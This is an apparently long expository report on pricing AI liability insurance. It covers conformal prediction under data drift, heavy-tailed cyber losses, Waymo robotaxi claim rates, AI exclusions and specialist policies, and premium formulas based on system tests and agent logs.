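Giving recent years more weight helps when the drift is gradual. Suppose the claim probability was 2%, 4% and 6% in the past three years and will be 8% next year, with 500 calibration policies from each past year. With equal weights, coverage can fall by up to 4 points. If each year gets a quarter of the weight of the year after it, coverage can fall by at most 2.6 points. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target over a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to it.

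Giving older claims less weight reduces the effective sample size. A finite 99% bound requires weights that add up to at least 99. If the insurer in the running example uses half of its roughly twenty claims a year for training, about ten a year remain for calibrating a bound on claim size. Each year's weight must then be at least about 90% of the next year's, so claims from ten years ago still count at least about a third as much as new ones. If the weights fell any faster, the total could never reach 99, however long the insurer kept records.

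The method makes no assumption about how the data drift, but the limit on lost coverage depends on next year's distribution, which the insurer doesn't know. The insurer also has to choose the weights without looking at the data. It can use the result to work out how a supposed change would affect the coverage rate, as in the example, but not to find out how large the change will be.

### Reweighting for a different mix of policyholders

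An insurer that knows how its policyholders have changed can correct for the change. Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes but the distribution of losses for any given features stays the same. The insurer then weights each past case by how common its features will be next year divided by how common they were before.

In the adverse selection example, careful firms fell from 80% of the portfolio to two thirds, and careless firms rose from 20% to one third. The insurer would give each past record of a careful firm a weight of 0.83 and each record of a careless firm a weight of 1.67. The weighted claim probability is 2.7%, which is correct for the new group.

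The weighting correction works only if the insurer can tell the two kinds of firm apart. Adverse selection is a problem because buyers know things about their safeguards that the insurer doesn't. If all firms look the same to the insurer, each gets a weight of one and the correction has no effect.

Changes to the AI or the law also violate the assumption, because they change the losses of firms whose features stay the same. Xu and colleagues found that many high-risk actions in a log often indicated failure in coding tasks, but that in customer service an agent could fail by doing too little. If an insurer used the number of risky actions as a feature without recording the type of task, a shift from coding to customer service would change how that feature relates to failure. If no past policyholder let its agents spend money, reweighting the old records cannot make them represent a new policyholder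 that does.

The insurer also has to estimate the weights accurately. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* points out that when the distribution hasn't shifted, the covariate-shift method has no guarantee if its weights are wrong, while a method with weights fixed in advance keeps its full guarantee.

### Whether annual claims arrive fast enough to adapt

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It widens the intervals after too many misses and narrows them after too few. If α is the target miss rate, αₜ the miss rate used to set the intervals in round t, and mₜ the share of intervals that missed, the update is

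αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

where γ sets the size of the step. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the interval includes every possible loss, so there are no misses and αₜ rises again. If it reaches one, the interval is empty and everything misses, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

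(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

For a 1% target, a starting value of 1% and a step of 0.25, the gap between the average miss rate and the target after T rounds is at most about 4.96/T. It is therefore guaranteed to be within one percentage point after 496 rounds. If each policy produced its result before the insurer priced the next, the running example would provide 496 rounds in six months. But the results of annual policies arrive together at the end of the year, so 496 rounds would take 496 years. After ten rounds, which would take ten years, the average miss rate is guaranteed only to be within 50 points of the target.

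The method may do much better in practice than it guarantees. When the claim probability rises from 2% to 8%, the miss rate of a 99% bound rises from 1% to 4%. To bring the miss rate back to 1%, the insurer has to lower αₜ from 1% to 0.25%. A step size of 0.25 happens to do this in one update, whereas a step size of 0.05 would lower αₜ only to 0.85% in the first year and take about three years to make half the correction.

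But a large step overcorrects after shared failures. In the year when 15% of policies exceed their bounds, a step of 0.25 takes αₜ from 1% to −2.5%, and the upper bound becomes the policy limit. Each later year without misses adds back 0.25 percentage points, so the bound would stay at the limit for about ten years after one bad update.

Late claims cause a more persistent error. With an average reporting delay of 170 days, as for self-driving incidents, the insurer knows of only about 59% of claims at the end of the year. Bounds that miss 1% of the time then appear to miss only 0.59%, so the method lowers them. If the insurer never corrects its counts, its bounds end up missing about 1.7% of the time while its records show 1%.

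An insurer that waits for the missing claims has to set prices from older results. If it sets its 2028 prices in the autumn of 2027, it has complete results through 2026 at best. By January 2028, AI agents will have gone through about three eight-month cycles since the 2026 policies began. Claims-made policies shorten the wait, but the insurer still gets only one round of results a year.

Adaptive methods would work better on errors the insurer can observe directly than on claims. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test policyholders' systems repeatedly during the policy. If an insurer checked a sample of a chatbot's answers every day, it would have 496 rounds in about 16 months, and it could keep a valid interval around the number of wrong answers even as the model changed. To set a premium, it would still have to use its few, slow claims to estimate how many wrong answers lead to a claim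 and what those claims cost.

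## What cyber insurance and robotaxis show

An insurer with too few AI claims to set prices can look at cyber and robotaxi insurance, which already face some of the same problems. Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures, which can hit thousands of companies at once. These losses have been hard to predict but usually profitable to insure. Robotaxi insurance covers an AI system that has driven hundreds of millions of miles, all recorded by its operator. Claims have been rare, and insurers can measure how often they occur.

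### How heavy the tail of cyber losses is

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008), an early study of cyber losses, analysed 956 data breaches, mostly American, from 2000 to 2008. It measured each breach by the number of identities stolen rather than money lost. The sizes of breaches above about 70,000 identities followed a power law. The tail index was similar for companies, schools, governments and hospitals, and it stayed stable while the number of breaches rose steeply.

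Later studies measured financial losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites results by Eling and Wirfs, who used a database of companies' operational losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, by Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), used events collected by the data firm Advisen, and *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used complaints to the French gendarmerie. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, by Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), returned to counting victims. They had a language model read insurance claims and identify events that affected at least two companies.

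| Study | Sample | Measure of size | Tail index | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 breaches, 2000–2008 | Identities stolen | 0.7 | Infinite |
| Eling and Wirfs | Operational losses | Money | 0.6 to 0.7 | Infinite |
| Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 events, 2008–2020 | Money | Below 1 | Infinite |
| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | Police complaints | Money | 1.24 | Finite |
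| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 shared events, 2020–2024 | Companies affected | 0.74 | Infinite |

Counts of companies or identities can't literally have an infinite mean, because both are finite. Other lines of insurance also have tails as heavy as cyber's. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* lists tail indices below 1 for some large commercial property losses at Lloyd's and about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses. Insurers have sold property and marine cover for centuries, with limits on what they pay.

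The tail of breach losses in dollars also differs from the tail in identities. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of identities raised to the power c, the tail index for cost is 0.7/c. The mean cost is finite if c is below 0.7, so that doubling the size of a breach raises its cost by less than about 62%. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as breaches get larger, so the tail in dollars is probably lighter than the tail in identities.

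### How thresholds and mixed losses distort the tail

Researchers usually fit the tail index to losses above some threshold. If losses follow a power law, the choice of threshold makes no difference on average. If they follow a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, the index rises with the threshold. For example, when the standard deviation of the losses' natural logarithm is 2, fitting a power law to the largest half of the losses gives an index of about 0.63, fitting it to the largest 5% gives 1.20, and fitting it to the largest 1% gives 1.48. One log-normal distribution could therefore produce nearly every index in the table. Henderson and colleagues couldn't rule out a log-normal distribution for their own data, where it fitted slightly better than the power law.

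Selective recording can also make the tail look too heavy. If the chance that a loss enters the database is proportional to its size raised to the power s, the recorded losses have a tail index of a − s instead of the true index a. With s at 0.5, a loss four times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, and a true index of 1.2 looks like 0.7. The distortion disappears only at sizes where the database records every loss. It could be large in the Advisen data, where only about 3% of more than 132,000 events had both a known cost and the company details that Malavasi and colleagues needed. Costs are probably more likely to become public when a company pays a large settlement or fine than when it quietly repairs a server.

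Small losses are also missing from the data. Maillart and Sornette found fewer breaches below 70,000 identities than their power law predicted. They concluded that the database had missed small breaches, since criminals had infected millions of home computers. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) found that estimates of the tail index also varied widely with the statistical method, and questioned how much of the heavy tail came from how people record losses.

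Mixing types of loss is also a problem, because the type with the heaviest tail dominates the largest losses. If 95% of events were invoice frauds with a tail index of 2 and 5% were self-spreading attacks with an index of 0.8, the far tail of the combined data would have an index of 0.8. An insurer that applied this index to every policy would overcharge companies that face only invoice fraud. For this reason, the study of French complaints proposes classifying attacks by tail index. An AI insurer that pooled chatbot refunds with class actions over hiring tools would have the same problem.

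The newest study shows how far insurers have to extrapolate. Four events in the claims data each caused roughly $1 billion or more of economic damage, and all four ranked in the top ten by number of victims. The largest was the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large would happen once every 206 years on average and cost about $200 billion, a loss they think the global insurance market could bear.

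The 206-year estimate is very uncertain. It is an average over 10,000 refits of the model, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and it gives the most weight to the refits in which the event is rarest. With an index of 0.74, an event 100 times as large as MOVEit is about 30 times as rare. The study estimates that a MOVEit-sized event happens every 4.2 years, so the larger event would happen about every 127 years.

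### What the ransomware surge did to loss ratios

A loss ratio is an insurer's claims costs divided by its premiums. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together American state regulators, has collected loss ratios for cyber insurance since 2015. According to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021), the average for the 20 largest cyber insurers rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020, as criminals locked more companies' files and demanded larger ransoms.

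Loss ratios vary widely between insurers. *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022) reports an analysis by the broker Aon that put the ratio for the whole market at 66% in 2021. But NAIC figures for the same year show 130.6% at AIG and 9.2% at Arch. With the running example's expenses, an insurer breaks even at a loss ratio of about 70%, so an insurer that relied on an accurate forecast for the market could still have made heavy losses.

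Aon's figures imply that the average claim rose from about $49,000 in 2019 to $91,833 in 2021. If all claims had grown by the same proportion and followed an exponential distribution, a 90% upper bound calibrated on 2019 claims would have contained about 70% of 2021 claims. With the same growth but a power-law tail of index 0.7, it would have contained about 84%. Coverage falls less with the heavier tail because fewer claims lie just below the bound.

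Insurers recovered mostly by changing their prices and terms. American insurers' cyber premiums rose from $2.75 billion in 2020 to $7.26 billion in 2022, while the number of policies fell slightly, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). According to NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024), insurers also raised deductibles and set lower limits for particular kinds of loss. For some industries, they cut the overall limit from $10 million to $5 million.

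The loss ratio on standalone cyber policies fell from 68% in 2021 to 43% in 2022. Carrier Management (2023), reporting figures from the rating agency Fitch, adds that ransomware had become less costly and more victims were refusing to pay, so higher prices were not the only cause. From 2015 to 2022, cyber's average loss ratio was seven points lower than that of workers' compensation, the next most profitable line, but it varied nearly three times as much from year to year.

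After the recovery, insurers cut cyber insurance prices for eight quarters in a row up to early 2026, while total premiums stayed roughly flat in 2025. The loss ratio rose to 53% that year, exceeding 50% for the first time since the surge, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

AI liability insurers might not be able to react as quickly as cyber insurers. About three quarters of cyber claims in 2021 were for the policyholder's own losses, and a company whose computers are locked has good reason to call its insurer that day. Liability claims come from other people, who may take years to sue. An AI insurer hit by a similar surge could sell underpriced policies for several more years before it saw the problem in its records. Cyber insurers may soon have some of the same trouble, since third-party claims are rising by 30%, according to Insurance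 Journal.

### How cyber insurers set prices without a long record

Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that AI insurers can follow the example of cyber insurers, who built their market before they had long claims histories. Cyber insurers assessed each company's exposure, worked through scenarios, used catastrophe models and passed much of the risk to reinsurers. Some began to test applicants' computer networks before deciding whether to offer coverage.

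These methods worked better for ordinary losses at single companies than for events that hit many companies at once. Henderson and colleagues say that insurers now have enough data to price ordinary losses by industry and company size. For events that hit many companies, insurers still depend on scenarios, and the worst-case loss estimates that the paper cites range from 0.2% to 2% of GDP. For a while, prices were also a source of data about losses. Woods, Moore and Simpson inferred the loss distribution implied by the premiums in 26 insurers' regulatory filings. That distribution reflects what insurers believed about cyber losses, which may differ from actual losses.

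Reinsurance let insurers sell cyber cover without knowing how large the losses could be from a single event that hit many policyholders. In 2022, insurers passed between 50% and 65% of global cyber premiums to reinsurers, according to the NAIC, and five reinsurers have about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market. The accumulation risk therefore moved to a handful of companies, and cyber cover could become scarce if one or two of them withdrew.

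Trout and colleagues think the usual practice of offering limited cover and expanding it as data accumulate will fail for AI agents, because the data will always describe older systems. Cyber insurers got through a near doubling of the average claim in two years without having predicted it, which gives Zhu some support. But they did so by watching their claims and repricing every year, which works only when claims arrive faster than the risk changes, so their experience also gives Trout and colleagues some support.

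### Robotaxi claims per mile

Robotaxis are AI deployments for which researchers have measured both claims and exposure. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared liability claims per mile for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers. Waymo says the first version of the study based its human benchmark on more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of driving. The researchers adjusted the benchmark for the zip codes where the robotaxis operated and for who was responsible.

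*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the results of the later version, which covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer per mile than human drivers. These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Compared with people driving recent cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

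Eleven claims are enough to show a large difference in claim frequency. If claims follow a Poisson distribution and the human benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 77% to 95% for property damage and 71% to 99% for injuries. An insurer could learn the frequency of ordinary claims from this study but not the cost of the worst ones. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would probably have had no fatal crash in 25.3 million miles.

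Waymo has an interest in the result, but an independent review by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports it. The review covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot, it found 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, which Jang cites, covered 7.1 million Waymo miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers had.

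Robotaxis are an unusually easy case for an insurer because of several features that a deployer's chatbot may lack entirely. One operator has all the cars and records, and it measures exposure in miles. Most claims are small and similar, since a crash usually involves one or two other road users. The victim knows at once that something went wrong and which company to sue, and courts have decades of experience in valuing vehicle damage and injuries.

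### What changes between cities and software versions

Even for robotaxis, past experience doesn't transfer easily to new conditions. Jang counted 648 Waymo crashes in federal reports from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 |
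| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 |

These rates are about 13 times the rate of liability claims in the Swiss Re study because the federal reports include crashes that never lead to a claim against Waymo. The differences between cities are partly due to how mileage was estimated. Jang had no mileage by city for this period, so he divided the total in proportion to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven. This assigns too few miles to Austin, where public service began only in 2025, and makes its crash rate too high.

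To set a rate for each city, Jang starts with credibility theory, the standard actuarial method for combining a small group's record with a larger one's:

city rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the overall rate

The weight Z is larger when a city has more exposure and when underlying rates differ more between cities. Phoenix gets a weight of 0.455, which raises its rate from 2.90 to 4.37. Austin gets 0.115, so its rate falls from 10.15 to 6.12, close to the overall rate of 5.59. An AI insurer could combine the records of different industries in the same way.

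Jang's fuller model also accounts for road layout, weather and software version, and forecasts crash rates for cities with no data. For Miami, the 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. The central forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2, well below the rate in any of the four cities with data, probably because they leave out the effect of the software version involved in most of the crashes. That effect multiplies the rate by about six in the fitted model. An insurer that used these central forecasts could badly underprice coverage in a new city.

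More miles in the same four cities would help little. Jang's simulations suggest that an insurer would need about twelve cities to tell whether matching new cities to similar old ones improves the forecast. The number of cities also limits a conformal bound. If a fifth city were exchangeable with the first four, the highest of their rates would be a valid upper bound at 80% coverage, and no finite bound could guarantee more coverage.

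### When the whole fleet makes the same mistake

All of Waymo's cars depend on closely related software, so the same fault can affect many of them. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo reported no injuries, updated the software across its fleet and formally recalled the old version in February 2024. It issued further software recalls in 2025, one after its cars hit gates and chains and another after they passed stopped school buses.

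The two minor collisions in Phoenix would hardly stand out in a claims record, but they show that Waymo's cars aren't independent risks. An insurer's risk depends largely on how many claims such a fault can cause before someone stops the cars. Waymo's published totals suggest that its fleet drove roughly 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At the claim rate in the Swiss Re study, that produces fewer than two claims a week. A faulty update that made claims ten times as common would produce about 17 a week, each from a separate, visible crash. The operator can also stop the whole fleet, or correct the software on every car, as Waymo did after the Phoenix collisions. In cyber insurance, one flaw can hit thousands of companies before anyone knows about it, and no single company can shut down all the affected systems.

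### Which AI deployments resemble which

A customer-service chatbot that answers questions about fares and refunds is closer to a robotaxi. The deployer can count its conversations, and a typical mistake costs one customer a small sum, as it did in the Air Canada case. With enough conversations, a deployer could measure claims per million conversations much as Waymo measures them per million miles. But a wrong answer is less visible than a crash, so many errors go unnoticed, and the deployer usually doesn't control model updates. Delivery robots are a better match because their accidents happen in public and their operators can recall the robots.

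The risk from AI agents that write code, move money or change company records is closer to cyber risk than to robotaxi risk. Attackers look for weaknesses in these agents and can use one weakness against every company that runs the same agent. An insurer could count an agent's tasks, but the size of a loss depends more on what the agent can access. Maillart and Sornette similarly inferred that once attackers were inside an organisation, stealing many identities took little more effort than stealing a few.

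Hiring tools don't fit the comparison with cyber insurance or robotaxis well. Deployers can count the applicants they screen, and attackers have little reason to interfere. But a biased scoring rule has the same bias at every employer that uses it, and nobody may notice the bias until a lawyer or regulator compares the results. The losses could then arrive together, as in a cyber event, but years later than most cyber claims.

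A deployment can also move from one group to the other even if the model doesn't change. If an airline lets its chatbot open customer accounts and issue payments, attackers have something to steal, and the previous year's claims per conversation no longer measure the main risk.

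## How AI liability cover is priced and limited today

Some insurers sell AI liability cover, although none can have a claims record like that of motor insurers. They keep limits low, exclude losses they don't want to cover and sometimes test the AI system before quoting a price. Researchers have also proposed pricing cover from AI agents' logs. Outsiders can't yet check any of these prices against actual claims.

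### Which insurers exclude AI losses and which cover them

According to *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026), RAND sorted American insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those whose policies don't mention them. The same insurer can exclude AI losses from one kind of policy and not mention them in another.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary, writes standard wording that appears in over 80% of American property and liability policies. Its optional exclusions for generative AI, which took effect in January 2026, remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. W.R. Berkley's exclusion for its specialty policies is much broader and extends to how a company trains its employees to use AI and what it tells the public about AI. It applies to any "actual or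 alleged use" of AI, so the policyholder could lose its cover if a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* found at least one filing in every state except Minnesota. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own, and RAND has no data on how many insurers have added the ISO clauses to their policies.

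Defenders of AI exclusions say that without them, underwriters might "just walk away from the risk" (interview in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Policyholders may not notice when their cover narrows. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers also narrow it through revised definitions and application questions, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, says most brokers' clients haven't checked their policies.

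CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of corporate insurance. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. The 80% exclusion rate overstates the coverage gap, because a company needs only one policy that covers a given risk. For example, employment practices insurance still covers discrimination by a hiring tool, so it matters little that a cyber policy doesn't.

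The largest group of insurers, which RAND identified by elimination, has policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. RAND concluded that this silence keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely. These insurers never charged separately for AI losses, so a deployer whose insurer adds an exclusion shouldn't expect a lower premium.

### What the affirmative policies pay for

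Affirmative cover names AI losses and promises to pay for them. The main products described by Hinton, CSIS, Risk & Insurance and Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) differ in what makes them pay:

| Insurer | Launched | Main buyers | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 2018 | Developers and deployers | AI performance below an agreed level, and losses from errors such as false or biased output |
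| Coalition | 2024 | Cyber policyholders | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes |
| AXA XL | 2024 | Companies with their own generative AI | Poisoned training data, unlicensed data and breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| Armilla | 2025 | Developers and deployers | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations |
| AIUC | 2025 | Companies that build or use AI agents | Losses caused by the agents |
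| Testudo | 2026 | Medium and large deployers | Lawsuits over generative AI, on a claims-made basis |
| Cowbell | 2026 | Small and medium American businesses | Liability for AI agents that act on their behalf |

Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million, which CSIS describes as the top of the specialist market. Start-ups with much less capital are also entering. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If that were all its capital, Harbor couldn't pay one claim at Armilla's highest limit.

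Product descriptions don't reliably show what an insurer will pay. Leung and colleagues counted a risk as covered whenever an insurer's public materials named it, and they call the result an upper bound on available cover. For example, AXA XL's clause doesn't apply to companies that merely use a service such as ChatGPT, which excludes many deployers.

Premiums are even harder to find than policy wording. The specialists advertise their limits but leave no public record of their prices, since RAND found no standalone AI policies in the state filings it read. The Geneva Association expects uncertainty to lead to high premiums and low limits, which could make the cover unaffordable for small businesses.

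An insurer that sells several kinds of policy can also limit its total AI losses with a "dedicated AI aggregate", Zhu's proposed cap on AI payments across a company's policies. If one faulty agent triggered a cyber policy, a professional liability policy and a product liability policy, each with a $1 million limit, the insurer could owe $3 million without the cap but only $1 million with a $1 million aggregate.

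### How little cover the largest developers can buy

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, according to press reports cited by CSIS. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, and says the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising, as Sellers reports.

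Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning isn't an estimate of how likely such an incident is. But Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, also says the insurance industry doesn't have enough capacity to cover model providers.

Both developers have reportedly considered using a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive sets money aside for claims, but the parent still bears the losses unless the captive buys reinsurance.

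### Pricing from tests instead of claims

Because claims tables lag behind the technology, Trout and colleagues want insurers to test each policyholder's current system instead. Even an up-to-date table would average over systems that share a model but differ in their instructions, data sources and safeguards. They propose this schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

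**Severity** is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from the few AI incidents with known costs and from similar incidents without AI, since a chatbot that copies a protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. They can also use red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as badly as possible. Red teaming finds only the worst failure the testers managed to cause, and an attacker with more time may find a worse one, so Trout and colleagues' claim that it bounds the largest losses seems too strong.

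**Probability** is how often the system fails per unit of use. Insurers can estimate it with performance evaluations, which give the system ordinary tasks and count its errors. **Exposure** is how much the policyholder uses the system, ideally measured by the model provider rather than guessed from revenue.

Suppose a deployer in the running example has a chatbot that handles 500,000 conversations a year and makes one serious error per 1,000 conversations in testing. The insurer should expect about 500 serious errors a year. To set a premium, it also needs to know what fraction of errors lead to claims. If one error in 25,000 does, the policy has 0.02 expected claims and, at $200,000 each, the usual pure premium of $4,000. If one in 10,000 does, the pure premium is $10,000. The tests can't show which rate is right, because they don't measure how often customers would notice an error, lose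 money and sue.

The **system factor** adjusts the price for features such as safeguards. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to offer discounts like those in nuclear and cyber insurance. They report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. For example, an AI design that keeps instructions separate from untrusted data deserves a larger discount than a filter that tries to recognise attacks. But a performance evaluation already measures the system with its safeguards on, so a separate discount would count them twice unless they prevented losses that the tests missed.

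The **sector factor** raises the price of cover in sectors where errors cost more. An agent can cause regulatory action and market losses in financial services, but usually not when managing a shop's stock. If the insurer has already used financial-sector losses to estimate severity, it again has to avoid double counting.

The **accumulation factor** raises the premium to cover failures that affect many policyholders at once. In the earlier example, such a failure raised the expected loss by 28%, which suggests a factor of 1.28. But the insurer also needs more capital for a bad year. If it adds half a standard deviation to the expected loss, as before, the total charge per policy rises from about $4,630 to $9,100, a factor of nearly two. The factor also depends on the insurer's other customers, because a deployer that uses the same model as they do adds more accumulation risk than one that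 doesn't.

Trout and colleagues consider this risk low or manageable for now, and suggest excluding losses from failures at model providers. That exclusion would bring the factor close to one, but leave deployers without cover when many of them needed it at once.

With a system factor of 0.8, a sector factor of 1.5, an accumulation factor of 1.28 and a profit margin of 6.1%, the formula gives a price of about $6,540 for the $4,000 pure premium. This excludes the insurer's expenses. Adding the running example's $300 of fixed expenses and 25% variable expenses raises the price to about $9,350.

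To keep the price current, Trout and colleagues propose repeating the tests about once a quarter and auditing the policyholder every year. Model providers could later supply much of the information automatically, such as which model version a deployer runs, whether it has switched off content filters, and whether its support chatbot has started giving financial advice.

### Where conformal intervals could enter

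Testing removes two of the main obstacles to conformal prediction, because the insurer can collect as many cases as it can afford and choose them at random. If it builds a large bank of realistic tasks and calibrates its intervals on a random sample of them, another task drawn at random from the bank is exchangeable with the sample by design, provided the AI system hasn't changed.

For a single task, however, the prediction interval would usually contain only "no error", just as an interval for a policy's annual loss can contain only zero. To set a price, the insurer needs the average error rate, and an ordinary confidence limit is the right way to bound it. If 1,000 random tasks produce one error, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.47%. At that rate, if one error in 25,000 leads to a claim, the pure premium could be as high as $19,000. With 100 errors in 100,000 tasks, the upper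 limit on the premium would fall to about $4,700.

Conformal bounds could be more useful for detecting changes. Suppose the insurer tests a chatbot every week on 1,000 newly drawn tasks and records the number of errors. After 19 weeks, the highest count is a valid 95% upper bound for the next week's count, as long as nothing has changed. If the next count exceeds that bound, the provider may have updated the model or the deployer may have removed a safeguard. The contract could then require a new audit. The insurer would have to accept up to two or three false alarms a year, or collect 99 weeks of results for a 99% bound.

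The guarantee applies only to tasks like those in the insurer's test bank. Customers may start asking about subjects that the insurer never tested, and attackers deliberately choose requests that cause failures. A deployer that knows the test tasks can also tune its system to pass them. The insurer could reduce these problems by keeping its tasks secret and sampling from the deployer's real conversations, but past conversations would still not be a random sample of future ones.

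### Pricing cover from agent logs

Xu and colleagues price individual tasks using the log of what an AI agent did. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, sending a message, making a payment or deleting something.
2. Score each action by how much damage it could do, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent is responsible. Multiply the result by how irreversible the action is, so that merely reading a file scores zero.
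3. Combine the average score with the scores of the worst actions, and convert the result into a claim probability p.
4. Use the customer's assets and the contract terms to calculate the expected payment.

The last step uses the formula

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where v reduces the payment if the agent's responsibility is hard to prove, ρ is the share of the loss that the policyholder keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. If p is 2%, v is 0.8, ρ is 10% and the average payment after the deductible and limit is $200,000, the expected payment is $2,880.

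Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. A flat price for each AI product was off by an average of $17,700 per task, while a price based on the customer, the task and the log was off by $569. They also used 1,000 real logs of coding agents and set prices for each type of customer using data from the other types. The average error fell from $4,067 to $271 for coding customers and from $6,080 to $1,890 for financial customers, of whom there were only 41.

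These errors measure the distance from L, so they mainly show how well a price can reproduce the researchers' own rules, as do the cross-subsidies in the same simulation. The detailed price also appears to use the log of the task being priced, which an insurer wouldn't have when it sold an annual policy. The insurer would have to rely on logs of earlier tasks or charge after each task.

Since L is an expected payment, the error also leaves out the randomness of real claims. In the running example, the correct pure premium of $4,000 differs from the actual loss by $4,000 for a policy without a claim and by $196,000 for one with a $200,000 claim. Its average error is $7,840, while a premium of zero would have an average error of only $4,000. Once insurers have real claims, they will need to judge prices another way, such as by checking whether premiums match total losses within each group of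 customers.

Part of the study compares the log scores with actual task outcomes. On 5,000 real coding logs, the score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network trained on the sequence of actions. The logs therefore contain some information about failure, but much less than one might infer from the fall from $17,700 to $569.

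Experts reviewed 300 of the rule-based loss labels and accepted 295 without changes. This supports the reasoning behind the labels, though reviewers who see a proposed answer may be inclined to accept it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit didn't confirm the dollar amounts, which they based on public incidents instead of closed insurance claims. They present their results as evidence about which pricing methods work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

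### What the theorem on agent logs requires

Xu and colleagues also prove a result about how much past data an insurer needs before logs improve its prices. With probability at least 1 − δ, using logs reduces the average squared pricing error by at least

Δ − K × B² × R² × √((d × ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here Δ is the improvement possible with unlimited data, n is the number of past tasks, B is the largest possible loss, d is the number of features taken from each log, and R limits the size of those features. The theorem doesn't specify the constant K, so an insurer can't use the formula to calculate how many tasks it needs, but the formula does show that this number is roughly proportional to B⁴ × d / Δ². If an insurer doubles its policy limit and the new limit reveals no further differences between tasks, it needs about 16 times as many tasks for the same guarantee.

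Xu and colleagues would not insure general-purpose agents, partly because a defined role keeps the number of features small. The theorem assumes that tasks are independent and come from one distribution, that losses have a maximum, and that expected losses depend linearly on the features. Split conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, but the theorem concerns the expected loss, which is what the insurer charges for.

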